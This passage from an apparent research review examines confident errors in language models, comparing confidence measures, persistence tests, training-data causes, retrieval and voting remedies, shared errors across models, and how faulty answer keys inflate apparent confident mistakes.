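Xu and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Mistral families on TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ). They had each model answer every question once, then applied every confidence measure to that answer. Token probability is averaged over the answer's length. Stated confidence comes in two forms, one given in the same reply as an answer and one in a second call. The table gives delusions as a percentage of errors.

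| Model and dataset | Error rate (%) | Token probability | Consistency | P(True) | Stated, same reply | Stated, second call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 28.8 | 25.5 | 20.1 | 35.3 | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ | 45.3 | 28.7 | 24.5 | 55.1 | 65.9 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 39.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 48.6 | 77.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ | 61.8 | 27.6 | 31.5 | 50.2 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
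| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 46.1 | 31.7 | 17.1 | 42.5 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Mistral-7B, NQ | 68.1 | 24.1 | 16.3 | 53.2 | 86.1 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, TriviaQA | 17.4 | 32.2 | 53.2 | 77.8 | 38.8 | 67.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, NQ | 39.1 | 38.2 | 56.2 | 84.2 | 67.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, TriviaQA | 24.7 | 23.4 | 41.9 | 71.9 | 29.8 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, NQ | 49.2 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 82.8 | 30.8 | 29.4 |

The share of errors that count as delusions depends more on the measure than on the model. On TriviaQA, 23.4% of Qwen2.5-72B's errors are delusions by token probability and 71.9% are by P(True) (the paper's text gives 79.1%, apparently an error). Using ranks instead of raw values changes the figures to 22.7% and 35.7%, so most of the gap came from how P(True) values are distributed.

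Larger models make fewer errors on TriviaQA, but a larger share of their errors are delusions, whether belief strength is measured by consistency or by P(True). Measured by consistency, delusions rose from 5.8% of answers across all questions for Llama-3.1-8B to 9.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found a similar pattern with a stricter definition, counting an error as self-consistent only if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly.

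Xu and colleagues' models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newer evidence rests on other definitions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, pooled runs by 53 course participants on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its 50 samples on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of entries, and 36% of those answers were wrong. In a smaller check with ten samples per question, 36% of high-agreement answers were wrong for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6. The pattern seems to continue in newer models, but these numbers probably overstate it, because some GPQA items appear to have wrong reference answers and part of the agreement comes from a bias toward certain answer letters. When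 Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%.

Combining measures removes some delusions, because an answer can have high confidence by one measure and low confidence by another. Xu and colleagues averaged token probability, consistency and P(True), then applied the rule to the average. With ranks, this gave a lower share of delusions than any of the three measures alone, for all five models on both datasets. On TriviaQA, between 12.6% and 23.3% of errors remained delusions. Without ranks, the benefit is much less reliable. In their headline example, Qwen2.5-72B, adding consistency to P(True) cut the share from 71.9% to 33.5%, but token probability alone gave a lower share, 23.4%.

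### Whether delusions persist

A psychiatric delusion is also hard to give up, so Xu and colleagues tested whether models abandon delusions less readily than other errors. In one test they used six prompts that encouraged the model, more or less strongly, to say "I don't know" when unsure. Under a mild prompt, Llama-3.1-8B refused 4.3% of the TriviaQA questions on which it had a delusion and 18.8% of those on which it had made another error. Under the prompt with the most refusals, the figures were 40.3% and 69.7%. The gap had the same direction for all three of the small models they tested. (The paper prints the same text for the two strictest prompts, although Llama refused far more often under one than the other, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

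Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Xu and colleagues took 10,000 TriviaQA training questions, replaced the model's wrong answers with "I don't know", and varied the share of these refusals from 10% to 90%. When refusals made up 10% of the training answers, Llama-3.1-8B refused 21.7% of its delusions and 43.9% of its other errors. At 50%, it refused 72.7% of its delusions and 91.3% of its other errors, but it also refused 56.9% of all questions, including at least a third of those it used to get right.

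Their tables don't report refusal rates for right answers, but the overall refusal rates allow an estimate. After the lightest fine-tuning, Llama refused 16.6% of all TriviaQA questions, which implies that it refused between 5% and 10% of the ones it had answered correctly. It therefore refused delusions at least twice as often as right answers, even though delusions are by definition held with more confidence than the average right answer. The difference roughly disappears on Natural Questions, which the fine-tuning data did not cover. Still, the TriviaQA result suggests that the model had some information about these errors that its confidence score did not reflect.

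Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found a related pattern using the model's behaviour instead of its confidence to define persistence. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B the same TriviaQA questions twice and kept the 81 errors that survived. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Although the model rarely corrected these errors, it abstained on 94% of them when given the option. It also abstained on 62% of the right answers that had survived the second asking.

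In their last test, Xu and colleagues showed the model its earlier answer and told it to reconsider, revising the answer if it found any problem and otherwise replying "I insist". Models insisted on delusions significantly more often than on other errors. Showing a model its own answer may encourage insistence in general. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview become more confident in an answer they have already chosen and resist changing it. But that bias would affect other errors too, so it doesn't by itself explain why models insisted more on delusions.

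How much room a model has to think may matter more. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave small open models multiple-choice questions and then replied to their answers, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With at most 96 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points even though it also abandoned 13.6% of its right answers. Xu and colleagues limited replies to 128 tokens when they measured confidence. If they used a similar limit in the reflection test, the models may have insisted on some wrong answers because they lacked the space to find the mistake. Tran also asked for a brief answer when re-asking questions, and told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong.

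### Delusions from training data

To study how delusions form, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ALCUNA, a dataset about invented entities, so they controlled everything the model learned about those entities. They made 20 training copies of each question and varied both the share of copies with a false answer, from 0% to 100%, and how many of the false answers agreed with each other.

Suppose 12 of the 20 copies are false. At the highest concentration, all 12 give the same false answer and outnumber the 8 correct copies. At the lowest, only 3 agree and the other 9 are scattered, so the correct answer is still the most common. As the share of false data grew, delusions increased fastest when the false answers were concentrated. When the false answers were scattered, delusions increased more slowly, and in some conditions they became rarer. These results are expected if a model learns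 the frequencies in its training text, and they fit the idea that some confident errors are common misconceptions.

Delusions can also arise without false training data. After training on 30,271 questions with only correct answers, the model still had 206 delusions. On average, each had 27 other training questions with similar wording and the same answer. The same could happen in ordinary text with the earlier Bond question. Many questions about the first James Bond film have the answer "Sean Connery", and a model may give that answer when asked about the first screen Bond.

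Xu and colleagues then removed every question that closely resembled one of the 206 or had the same answer, and retrained. The error rate fell from 6.8% to 3.8%, and delusions fell from 9.9% to 3.8% of errors. This evidence is weaker than it looks because every question closely resembles itself, so the rule also removed the 206 questions, and the second model was probably never tested on them. The filter removed 22% of the data in total, and the remaining questions may have been easier. A cleaner test would keep the 206 questions and remove only their neighbours. Longer training on the full data also reduced both delusions and errors in general.

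### Retrieval and voting as remedies

Giving the model relevant documents reduces delusions about as much as other errors. Xu and colleagues added 20 retrieved passages to each TriviaQA question and labelled delusions by token probability. For Llama-3.1-8B, delusions fell by 65% and other errors by 68%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the reductions were 68% and 69%. For Mistral-7B, delusions fell by 72%, more than the 55% reduction in other errors.

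This undermines the analogy with psychiatry, since resistance to contrary evidence is a large part of what makes a belief a delusion. The model also gave up most of Tran's 81 stubborn errors when the user stated the correct answer, adopting it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording. One retrieved sentence corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors if it contained the answer, and at most 12% (16% with a different way of marking answers) if it did not. In the worst case, sentences without the answer turned 70% of a model's right answers into wrong ones.

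Voting affects the two kinds of error less equally. In the method Xu and colleagues call multi-agent debating, one model answers and three others answer independently, without exchanging arguments. The system keeps the first answer only if enough of the others match it. The table shows the effect when at least two of the three had to match.

| Model that answered | Right answers lost | Delusions removed | Other errors removed |
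|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 62% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 73% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 83% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 56% | 89% |

Voting discards between a quarter and a third of the right answers. It also leaves 38% of Llama's delusions in place, because at least two of the three other models gave the same wrong answer, compared with only 16% of Llama's other errors. Models therefore seem to share confident errors more than other errors.

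### How far models share their errors

Larger comparisons confirm that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. The 2026 benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of its 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

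Two models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some models prefer certain letters. Ding accounted for the letter preferences, which alone would predict 38% agreement between GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on questions both got wrong. The two models were wrong on the same 14 of 46 GPQA questions and gave the same wrong answer on ten of them (71%). The same comparison with Claude Opus 4.7 gave six of twelve, which is too few to rule out chance. Most of these shared wrong answers had high consistency in both models, but a faulty reference answer would produce the same pattern.

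Shared failure also limits voting, which cannot select a right answer that no model gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same 5.2% of problems from MATH-500, a competition mathematics benchmark. That was about two and a half times the rate predicted from how often pairs of models fail together. The finding rests on only 17 problems, and the models may have failed them in different ways.

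Outside multiple choice, the overlap can be much smaller. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample and found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. This test is stricter than Xu and colleagues' vote, which required only one matching answer from each of two models, and free answers can be wrong in many more ways than three fixed options can.

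Disagreement between models still helps catch confident errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of answers on which the model's own samples showed the least uncertainty, and found that other models disagreed significantly more with the wrong ones. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used a second model's token probabilities to measure how surprising the first model's answer was. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this measure detected errors better than the first model's own entropy in 12 of 15 pairs. Agreement from a second model is therefore some evidence that a confident answer is right, but weaker evidence than if the two models' errors were independent.

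### Problems with the definition

Because the threshold comes from the right answers, a wrong answer can become a delusion or stop being one without any change in its own confidence. In the ten-answer example, raising the confidence of one right answer from 0.55 to 0.85 would lift the mean to 0.90, and the error at 0.88 would no longer count as a delusion. Differences in delusion rates between models or datasets therefore partly reflect how confidence is distributed among their right answers.

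A relative threshold is still practical, because "more confident than a typical right answer" means roughly the same for P(True) and consistency, while a score of 0.8 does not. It also picks out errors that a filter would let through if it kept typical right answers. But the number of right answers above the same threshold is missing. If half of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers on TriviaQA are above its token-probability threshold, then about 17% of all the answers above it are wrong, compared with 29% overall, so an answer in the "delusion" range is still more likely to be right than average.

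Stated confidence causes a more serious problem because models use little of the scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models 524 TriviaQA questions. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence for 91.7% of their answers. Two of the seven, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are also in Xu and colleagues' study. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models cluster on a few round numbers and stay near the top even when the scale runs from 60 to 100.

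When confidence scores are bunched this closely, a small shift in the mean can reclassify nearly every error. Suppose a model states 95% for nine answers in ten, whether they are right or wrong. If it states 100% for the rest, the mean for right answers is 95.5% and only a tenth of its errors are delusions. If it states 80% for the rest, the mean is 93.5% and nine tenths are. Its confidence gives no information about which answers are right in either case. Mistral-7B's 92% may well be an artefact of this kind. Replacing the scores with ranks doesn't fix the problem, because tied answers remain tied, and it only moves Mistral's figure for confidence stated in the same reply from 91.8% to 90.9%.

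The best reply is to ignore the stated-confidence columns, since Xu and colleagues note that these methods are unreliable and leave them out when combining measures. When confidence is measured by token probability, whose values cluster less, delusions make up between 21% and 38% of errors for every model and dataset in the table. Using ranks instead of raw values changes these figures by less than five percentage points.

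The persistence results face a different objection. Xu and colleagues first select the errors with the highest confidence and then find that models are slower to give them up. This may be little more than measuring the same fact twice, because an answer with nearly all the probability on the first attempt is likely to have most of it on the second. Tan and colleagues' results include a clear case of this problem, in which semantic entropy was no better, or little better, than chance at detecting self-consistent errors, but those errors were selected for having no variation between samples.

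Other measures in the same experiment are more informative because they played no part in the selection. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, P(True) separated right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.76, but from self-consistent errors with only 0.63. For token probability, the figures were 0.82 and 0.63. So errors that look confident by one measure tend to look confident by others too. Confidence in a first answer also predicted what a model would do after fine-tuning, which was not guaranteed. The measures therefore seem to share something real, whether or not it should be called belief.

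The idea that delusions are a separate kind of error is harder to defend. Xu and colleagues compare two groups, one above the confidence threshold and one below. A steady decline in refusals as confidence rises would produce the same gap between the groups as a sudden change at the threshold. Plotting refusals against confidence, separately for right and wrong answers, would show which occurs.

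## Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Some of the delusions Xu and colleagues describe may be false answers that a model learned as true because its training text repeated them often enough. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude such cases by using only questions that a model had already answered correctly. They looked for small changes to the prompt that made the same model give a wrong answer with high certainty. They call these errors CHOKE, short for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence".

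### The three checks

An error has to pass three checks to count as CHOKE:

1. The model knows the answer. It answers the plain question six times, once by always taking the most likely token and five times at a temperature of 0.5, and all six answers match the reference exactly.
2. The model gets the question wrong when a short introduction comes before it.
3. The model's certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold.

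In one of their examples, the question is which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained further to follow instructions, answered "hydrogen chloride" to the plain question. With the introduction, it answered "hydrogen gas" and gave the first word of that answer a probability of 0.98.

Simhi and colleagues used two introductions. In the child framing, the user is working on a big school project and asks for help with the hard parts. In the Alice-Bob framing, two students face a difficult test. They need two out of four to pass, and guessing is better than leaving a blank. Alice, the smarter student, asks the questions, and Bob "will try his best". The Alice-Bob text also contains deliberate spelling mistakes.

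They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy, where a low value means high certainty.

### Setting the threshold

For the third check, Simhi and colleagues chose the threshold that best separates wrong answers from right ones. For a possible threshold $t$, let $E(t)$ be the number of confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a certainty above $t$, and let $U(t)$ be the number of unsure right answers, with a certainty below $t$. The chosen threshold is the one that makes the sum of the two smallest:

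$$T^* = \arg\min_t \,\bigl[\,E(t) + U(t)\,\bigr]$$

In this example of twelve invented certainty scores, six wrong answers score 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.92, and six right answers score 0.30, 0.55, 0.65, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.98.

| Threshold | Errors above it | Right answers below it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
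| 0.80 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.93 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The best threshold is anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, and two of the six errors lie above it. (Xu and colleagues' rule, the mean confidence of the right answers, would put the threshold at 0.71 and count only one.)

Real data have far more right answers than wrong ones, because the first check keeps only questions the model can answer. For Llama on TriviaQA with the child framing, there were 17,180 right answers and 643 errors, about 27 to 1. This imbalance would lower the best threshold. If each right answer in the example stood for ten, a threshold of 0.50 would misclassify 2 + 10 = 12 answers, while 0.27 would still misclassify only 4. The best threshold would then lie between 0.25 and 0.30, and four of the six errors would count as confident.

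Simhi and colleagues saw the same effect in early runs, so they sampled equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This makes the threshold stricter, so their claim that confident errors are common is harder to support. The drawback is that more right answers fall below the threshold.

### How many of the errors are confident

Simhi and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known questions had certainty above the threshold, depending on the model, framing and certainty measure.

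The tuned models made their errors with higher certainty. In the child framing, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. This finding is mainly about calibration, because if tuning also raises the certainty of correct answers, a higher threshold could separate them from errors as well as before.

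Errors from the larger Gemma-2-27B were about as certain as those from Gemma-2-9B, and in some cases slightly more certain. This comparison covers only two sizes from one family, but it agrees with the earlier evidence that confident errors don't disappear as models grow.

These percentages are shares of only 643 errors, which are 3.6% of the known questions in that test. If a fifth of those errors were confident, CHOKE would affect about 0.7% of the questions Llama knows. If 80% of the right answers were also above the threshold, fewer than 1% of the confident answers would be wrong, although a user would have no sign of which ones.

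### Whether confident errors are more than noise

Ordinary overlap between the certainty scores of right and wrong answers could produce the entire reported range of 10% to 40%, so the range doesn't show that confident errors are a special group. Any certainty measure that separates right from wrong answers imperfectly will leave some errors above the best threshold. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width whose averages are two standard deviations apart. With equal numbers in each group, the best threshold is halfway between the averages, and 16% of the errors lie above it. That share is 10% if the averages are 2.6 standard deviations apart, and 40% if they are half a standard deviation apart.

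Simhi and colleagues answered this objection by comparing the child and Alice-Bob framings. If high certainty in a wrong answer is a matter of luck, then the confident errors in each framing should be a random selection of that framing's errors, and the two selections would share few questions. Simhi and colleagues measured this overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

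For Llama on TriviaQA, using first-token probability, the overlap was 27.4%. Random subsets of the errors, of the same sizes, had an average overlap of 3.6%. At these rates, two sets of 100 questions would have 43 and 7 questions in common, respectively. Chance could not plausibly explain any of the models' results on either dataset. The result also held for the other two certainty measures, although the overlap was usually smaller with semantic entropy.

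The random figure is low partly because many questions caused an error in only one framing. Simhi and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only questions that the model got wrong in both framings. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap of confident errors rose to 47.2%, compared with 7.4% for random subsets.

A harder comparison takes the errors with the *lowest* certainty, in the same numbers, and measures their overlap across the framings. The results for TriviaQA were:

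| Model | Random errors (%) | Least certain errors (%) | CHOKE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral | 5.1 | 22.6 | 28.2 |
| Gemma | 3.5 | 18.9 | 23.0 |
| Llama, tuned | 7.3 | 10.4 | 19.4 |
| Mistral, tuned | 8.0 | 14.4 | 36.5 |
| Gemma, tuned | 8.1 | 19.4 | 35.7 |

The least certain errors also recur far more than random ones do, so much of the overlap can be explained without a special kind of error. A model's certainty about a question, high or low, tends to carry over from one prompt to another. This rules out pure noise, but confident errors could still be the upper end of a single range. The tuned models give better evidence for a distinct group, since their confident errors overlap roughly twice as much as their least certain ones.

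There are two other possible explanations for the overlap. CHOKE answers had shorter first tokens on average than uncertain errors, and Simhi and colleagues could not explain why. A short token can be the start of many different answers, so its probability may overstate the model's certainty about the whole answer. (Semantic entropy, which uses whole answers, doesn't have this problem.)

The other explanation is that correct answers were marked wrong because they were missing from the answer key. A model will probably be confident in such an answer and give it again. Simhi and colleagues removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors with rules that looked for matches such as synonyms and similar spellings, but two of the six CHOKE examples they print still look correct. Gemma changed its answer from "biodiversity" to "species richness", the more precise term, when asked for the measure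 of the number of species in an area. Its tuned version changed its answer from June Lockhart to Molly Parker when asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. Lockhart played her in the 1960s series and Parker in the 2018 remake.

### Filters based on certainty

A confidence filter that uses the measure and threshold that defined the CHOKE errors will miss all of them. Simhi and colleagues tested three filters on errors the models made despite knowing the answer. Each filter used a different measure: first-token probability, the number of distinct answers among several samples, or predictive entropy, which is high when the sampled answers have low probabilities on average. All three missed a considerable share of the errors, and counting distinct answers did worst.

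The final version of the paper, which Simhi and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, also reports that existing mitigation methods do worse on CHOKE than on hallucinations in general. It introduces a method that did better on CHOKE than the existing ones by using a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. *HACK*, a follow-up with some of the same authors, reports an advantage of between 1% and 5% for its own probe-based method, so most of the problem remains.

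### What it means to know the answer

The claim that the model "knew" the answer depends on the first check. All six answers in that check come from the same prompt format, so it tests whether the model repeats an answer more than whether it gives the same answer to a reworded question. The check also includes three worked examples, while the framed prompts contain only one, and this difference alone may cause some of the errors. In the Alice-Bob framing, the model could also give a wrong answer because that fits the character of Bob, a weaker student who needs only half marks.

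*HACK* addresses the problem with Bob by using more neutral prompts. Some included instructions to be accurate and truthful, while others resembled ordinary requests to an assistant. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B got a known question wrong with each prompt.

| Prompt | TriviaQA (%) | Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic request | 5.2 | 10.6 |
| Told to be truthful | 5.3 | 11.9 |
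| Alice-Bob | 6.2 | 13.9 |

Playing a weak student explains only a small part of the errors. Under one of the truthful prompts, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. In this study, between 9% and 43% of errors on known questions were confident, about the same range as before.

Luck in the first check is also unlikely to explain much. The three models *HACK* tested gave between one and five correct answers out of six on only 3% to 5% of questions. If the models had answered many of the "known" questions correctly by luck, far more questions should have fallen into this middle group.

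*HACK* also found some evidence inside the models by using steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity to push it away from wrong answers and towards right ones. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should work only if the model has the answer stored. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% of errors on questions where all six answers had been wrong. The difference supports the first check, although steering still failed on about four fifths of the errors it should have been able to correct.

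The errors that any two models made on known questions overlapped by only 9% to 16%, which suggests that asking a second model would catch many of these errors. But the figures cover all such errors, and the confident ones may overlap more.

### Confabulations and semantic illusions

The October 2026 paper *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* proposes a general test for whether a model that gave a wrong answer can give the right one. If any rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer without adding information, the paper calls the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a well-known puzzle that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. If every version fails, the paper calls the error a confabulation, unless the model expresses doubt in at least one of them. It classifies those cases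 as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucinations.

CHOKE errors count as semantic illusions under this test because the model answers the plain question correctly. But the test requires only one right answer, a much weaker standard of knowledge than the six out of six that Simhi and colleagues required. When each question was reworded 30 ways, a Gemma model answered the median semantic-illusion question correctly under only 17% of the rewordings, and a Llama model under 13%.

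Some of these right answers may be guesses. A model with an independent 5% chance of guessing correctly on each rewording would get at least one right answer in 40% of cases with ten rewordings and in 79% with thirty. More rewordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the paper treats its count of confabulations as an upper limit on the knowledge a model can't reach. It recommends about ten rewordings because the labels they produce agree well with those from all thirty.

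"Confident" also has a different meaning here. An answer counts as confident if the model doesn't express doubt in words, even if the answer's token probability is low. Many semantic illusions would therefore fail Simhi and colleagues' third check.

The paper re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two models. The correction methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. This is partly true by definition, since a semantic illusion is an error that some change of prompt has already corrected. More surprisingly, confabulations remained the hardest to correct even when the model received outside information. The detection methods were best at finding errors that readers could already see, since they gave higher scores to answers that openly expressed doubt than to either type of hallucination.

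If a model can already produce the right answer, a better prompt may be an easier fix than adding a search system or retraining. In a review of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of those had not tested whether rewording the question would have been enough.

### When a familiar association wins

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model may fail to use a fact it has learned because the prompt can trigger a common association from the training text that outweighs the detail on which the answer depends. In their example, the model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions but did *not* formulate special relativity. The negation rules out Einstein, but a model may still choose him because the words "special relativity"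 are strongly associated with him.

Their theory puts this as a ratio. Let $y_s$ be the answer that the familiar association suggests and $y^*$ the right one. Under their assumptions, for a prompt $z$,

$$\frac{P(y_s \mid z)}{P(y^* \mid z)} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi^*} \cdot \frac{P(y_s \mid z, s)}{P(y^* \mid z, *)}$$

Here $\pi_s$ and $\pi^*$ are the frequencies of the two associations in the training text, and the last fraction compares how strongly each association leads to its own answer. If that fraction is 1 and the familiar association is 20 times as common, the wrong answer is about 20 times as likely as the right one, so its probability is about 95%. This would explain why such errors can be confident.

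The result depends heavily on Hu and colleagues' assumption that, once the two candidates are fixed, the rest of the prompt does not change their relative probability in the model. Since the rest of the prompt contains the decisive detail, this comes close to assuming that the detail does not affect the model's answer. They say the assumption fits candidates that rarely appear together in training text, and that a model may avoid the error if its training text compares the two. The theory therefore describes how the errors would arise under certain conditions, but doesn't establish how often those conditions hold.

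Their experiments are more informative. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a short biography that fits both scientists, then a fact that rules out one of them. They also asked the models about the relevant facts separately. When models gave only a name, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families. In many of the errors, the model had answered the separate factual questions correctly.

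A second set of 500 questions needs no specialist knowledge. A question of this type is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, but the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. The Gemini model got 3.6% of the 500 wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Hu and colleagues selected questions with a tempting wrong answer, so these are not error rates for everyday advice. The tests recorded only whether each choice was right or wrong, so we can't tell how many of the errors were confident.

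*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* finds that associations, such as the one between a surname and a nationality, produce confident errors that persist in larger models and that existing detectors miss. If a surname is strongly associated with one country, for example, a model may confidently say that a person with that surname comes from there, even when they don't.

### Easy questions asked many times

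The strongest current systems also fail on questions they can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The benchmark compares how often a model succeeds at least once within a family with how often it succeeds every time.

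The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and succeeded at least once in every family. When they had to succeed every time, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

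For the best models, the gap is about what a small error rate would produce. If each of four independent attempts has a 98% chance of being right, all four are right 92% of the time. The stricter score is still useful to someone who wants to automate a task that must work every time. But it exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts.

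Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The benchmark doesn't measure confidence, and its errors could be easy or hard for a filter to detect. If a model miscounts the mugs on one attempt and gets them right on the next three, asking again will reveal the problem. If it always miscounts one picture but gets the other three variants right, its answers to that picture will be consistent, and only the variants will show that it can do the task.

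## Confident errors that turn out to be marking errors

Some confident errors are right answers that the tester marked wrong. The answer key may be mistaken, the question may have more than one good answer, or the marking program may not recognise a right answer that is worded differently. Simhi and colleagues counted Gemma's answer "species richness" as an error, but it was probably right.

A model is usually confident when it knows an answer, so a right answer that a faulty answer key marks wrong tends to look like a confident error. Real mistakes more often come with some doubt. The key is therefore most likely to be wrong where it contradicts the model's most confident answers.

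### How a few faulty keys add up

Suppose a model is truly right 95% of the time, and is confident in 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Suppose also that 3% of the questions have a faulty key that rejects whatever the model answers. On those questions, the chance of a confident answer marked wrong is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. On the sound questions it is only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, because the model has to make a real mistake and be confident in it. Bayes' rule combines these chances with the share of faulty keys:

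$$P(\text{faulty key} \mid \text{confident, marked wrong}) = \frac{0.03 \times 0.77}{0.03 \times 0.77 + 0.97 \times 0.01} \approx 0.70$$

So 3% of the keys account for 70% of the apparent confident errors, but only 15% of the answers marked wrong that the model was unsure of. The next table repeats this calculation for 1,000 questions and models of different accuracy.

| True accuracy | Confident errors on questions with faulty keys | Confident errors on sound questions | Share with faulty keys |
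|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 97 | 13% |
| 80% | 20 | 39 | 34% |
| 95% | 23 | 10 | 70% |
| 99% | 24 | 2 | 92% |

As models improve, their real errors disappear but the faulty keys stay.

Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have a faulty question or answer key. After two people had agreed on every answer, a third answered 1,000 random questions, and the grading model marked 56 of those answers wrong. Only 13 of the 56 were the third person's own errors. Another 15 were grading mistakes and 28 were due to a real problem with the question or the key, so more than three quarters of the apparent errors were marking errors.

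The calculation assumes that a model is as confident on faulty questions as on sound ones. That is reasonable if the question is clear and only the answer key is wrong, but less so if the question is vague or contradictory. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) repaired flawed questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that models' average confidence on them rose by about 2 to 11 percentage points. The most common faults in SimpleQA were ambiguous questions, conflicting sources and questions with several right answers, so 70% is probably too high for that benchmark.

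### An audit of 100 TriviaQA questions

Meyer and colleagues started with 100 trivia questions and inspected every apparent error by hand. Their program had compared each answer with TriviaQA's list of accepted answers after tidying up the text. It rejected "Hazell" where the list had "James Hazell", and "Dolenz, The Monkees" where it had "Mickey Dolenz (The Monkees)". They dropped a question about the origin of French fries because the answer is disputed, so their results cover 99 questions.

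| | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent errors in 100 answers | 14 | 12 |
| Right answers marked wrong | 4 | 3 |
| Disputed question dropped | 1 | 1 |
| Errors left in 99 answers | 9 | 8 |
| Accuracy before the audit | 86% | 88% |
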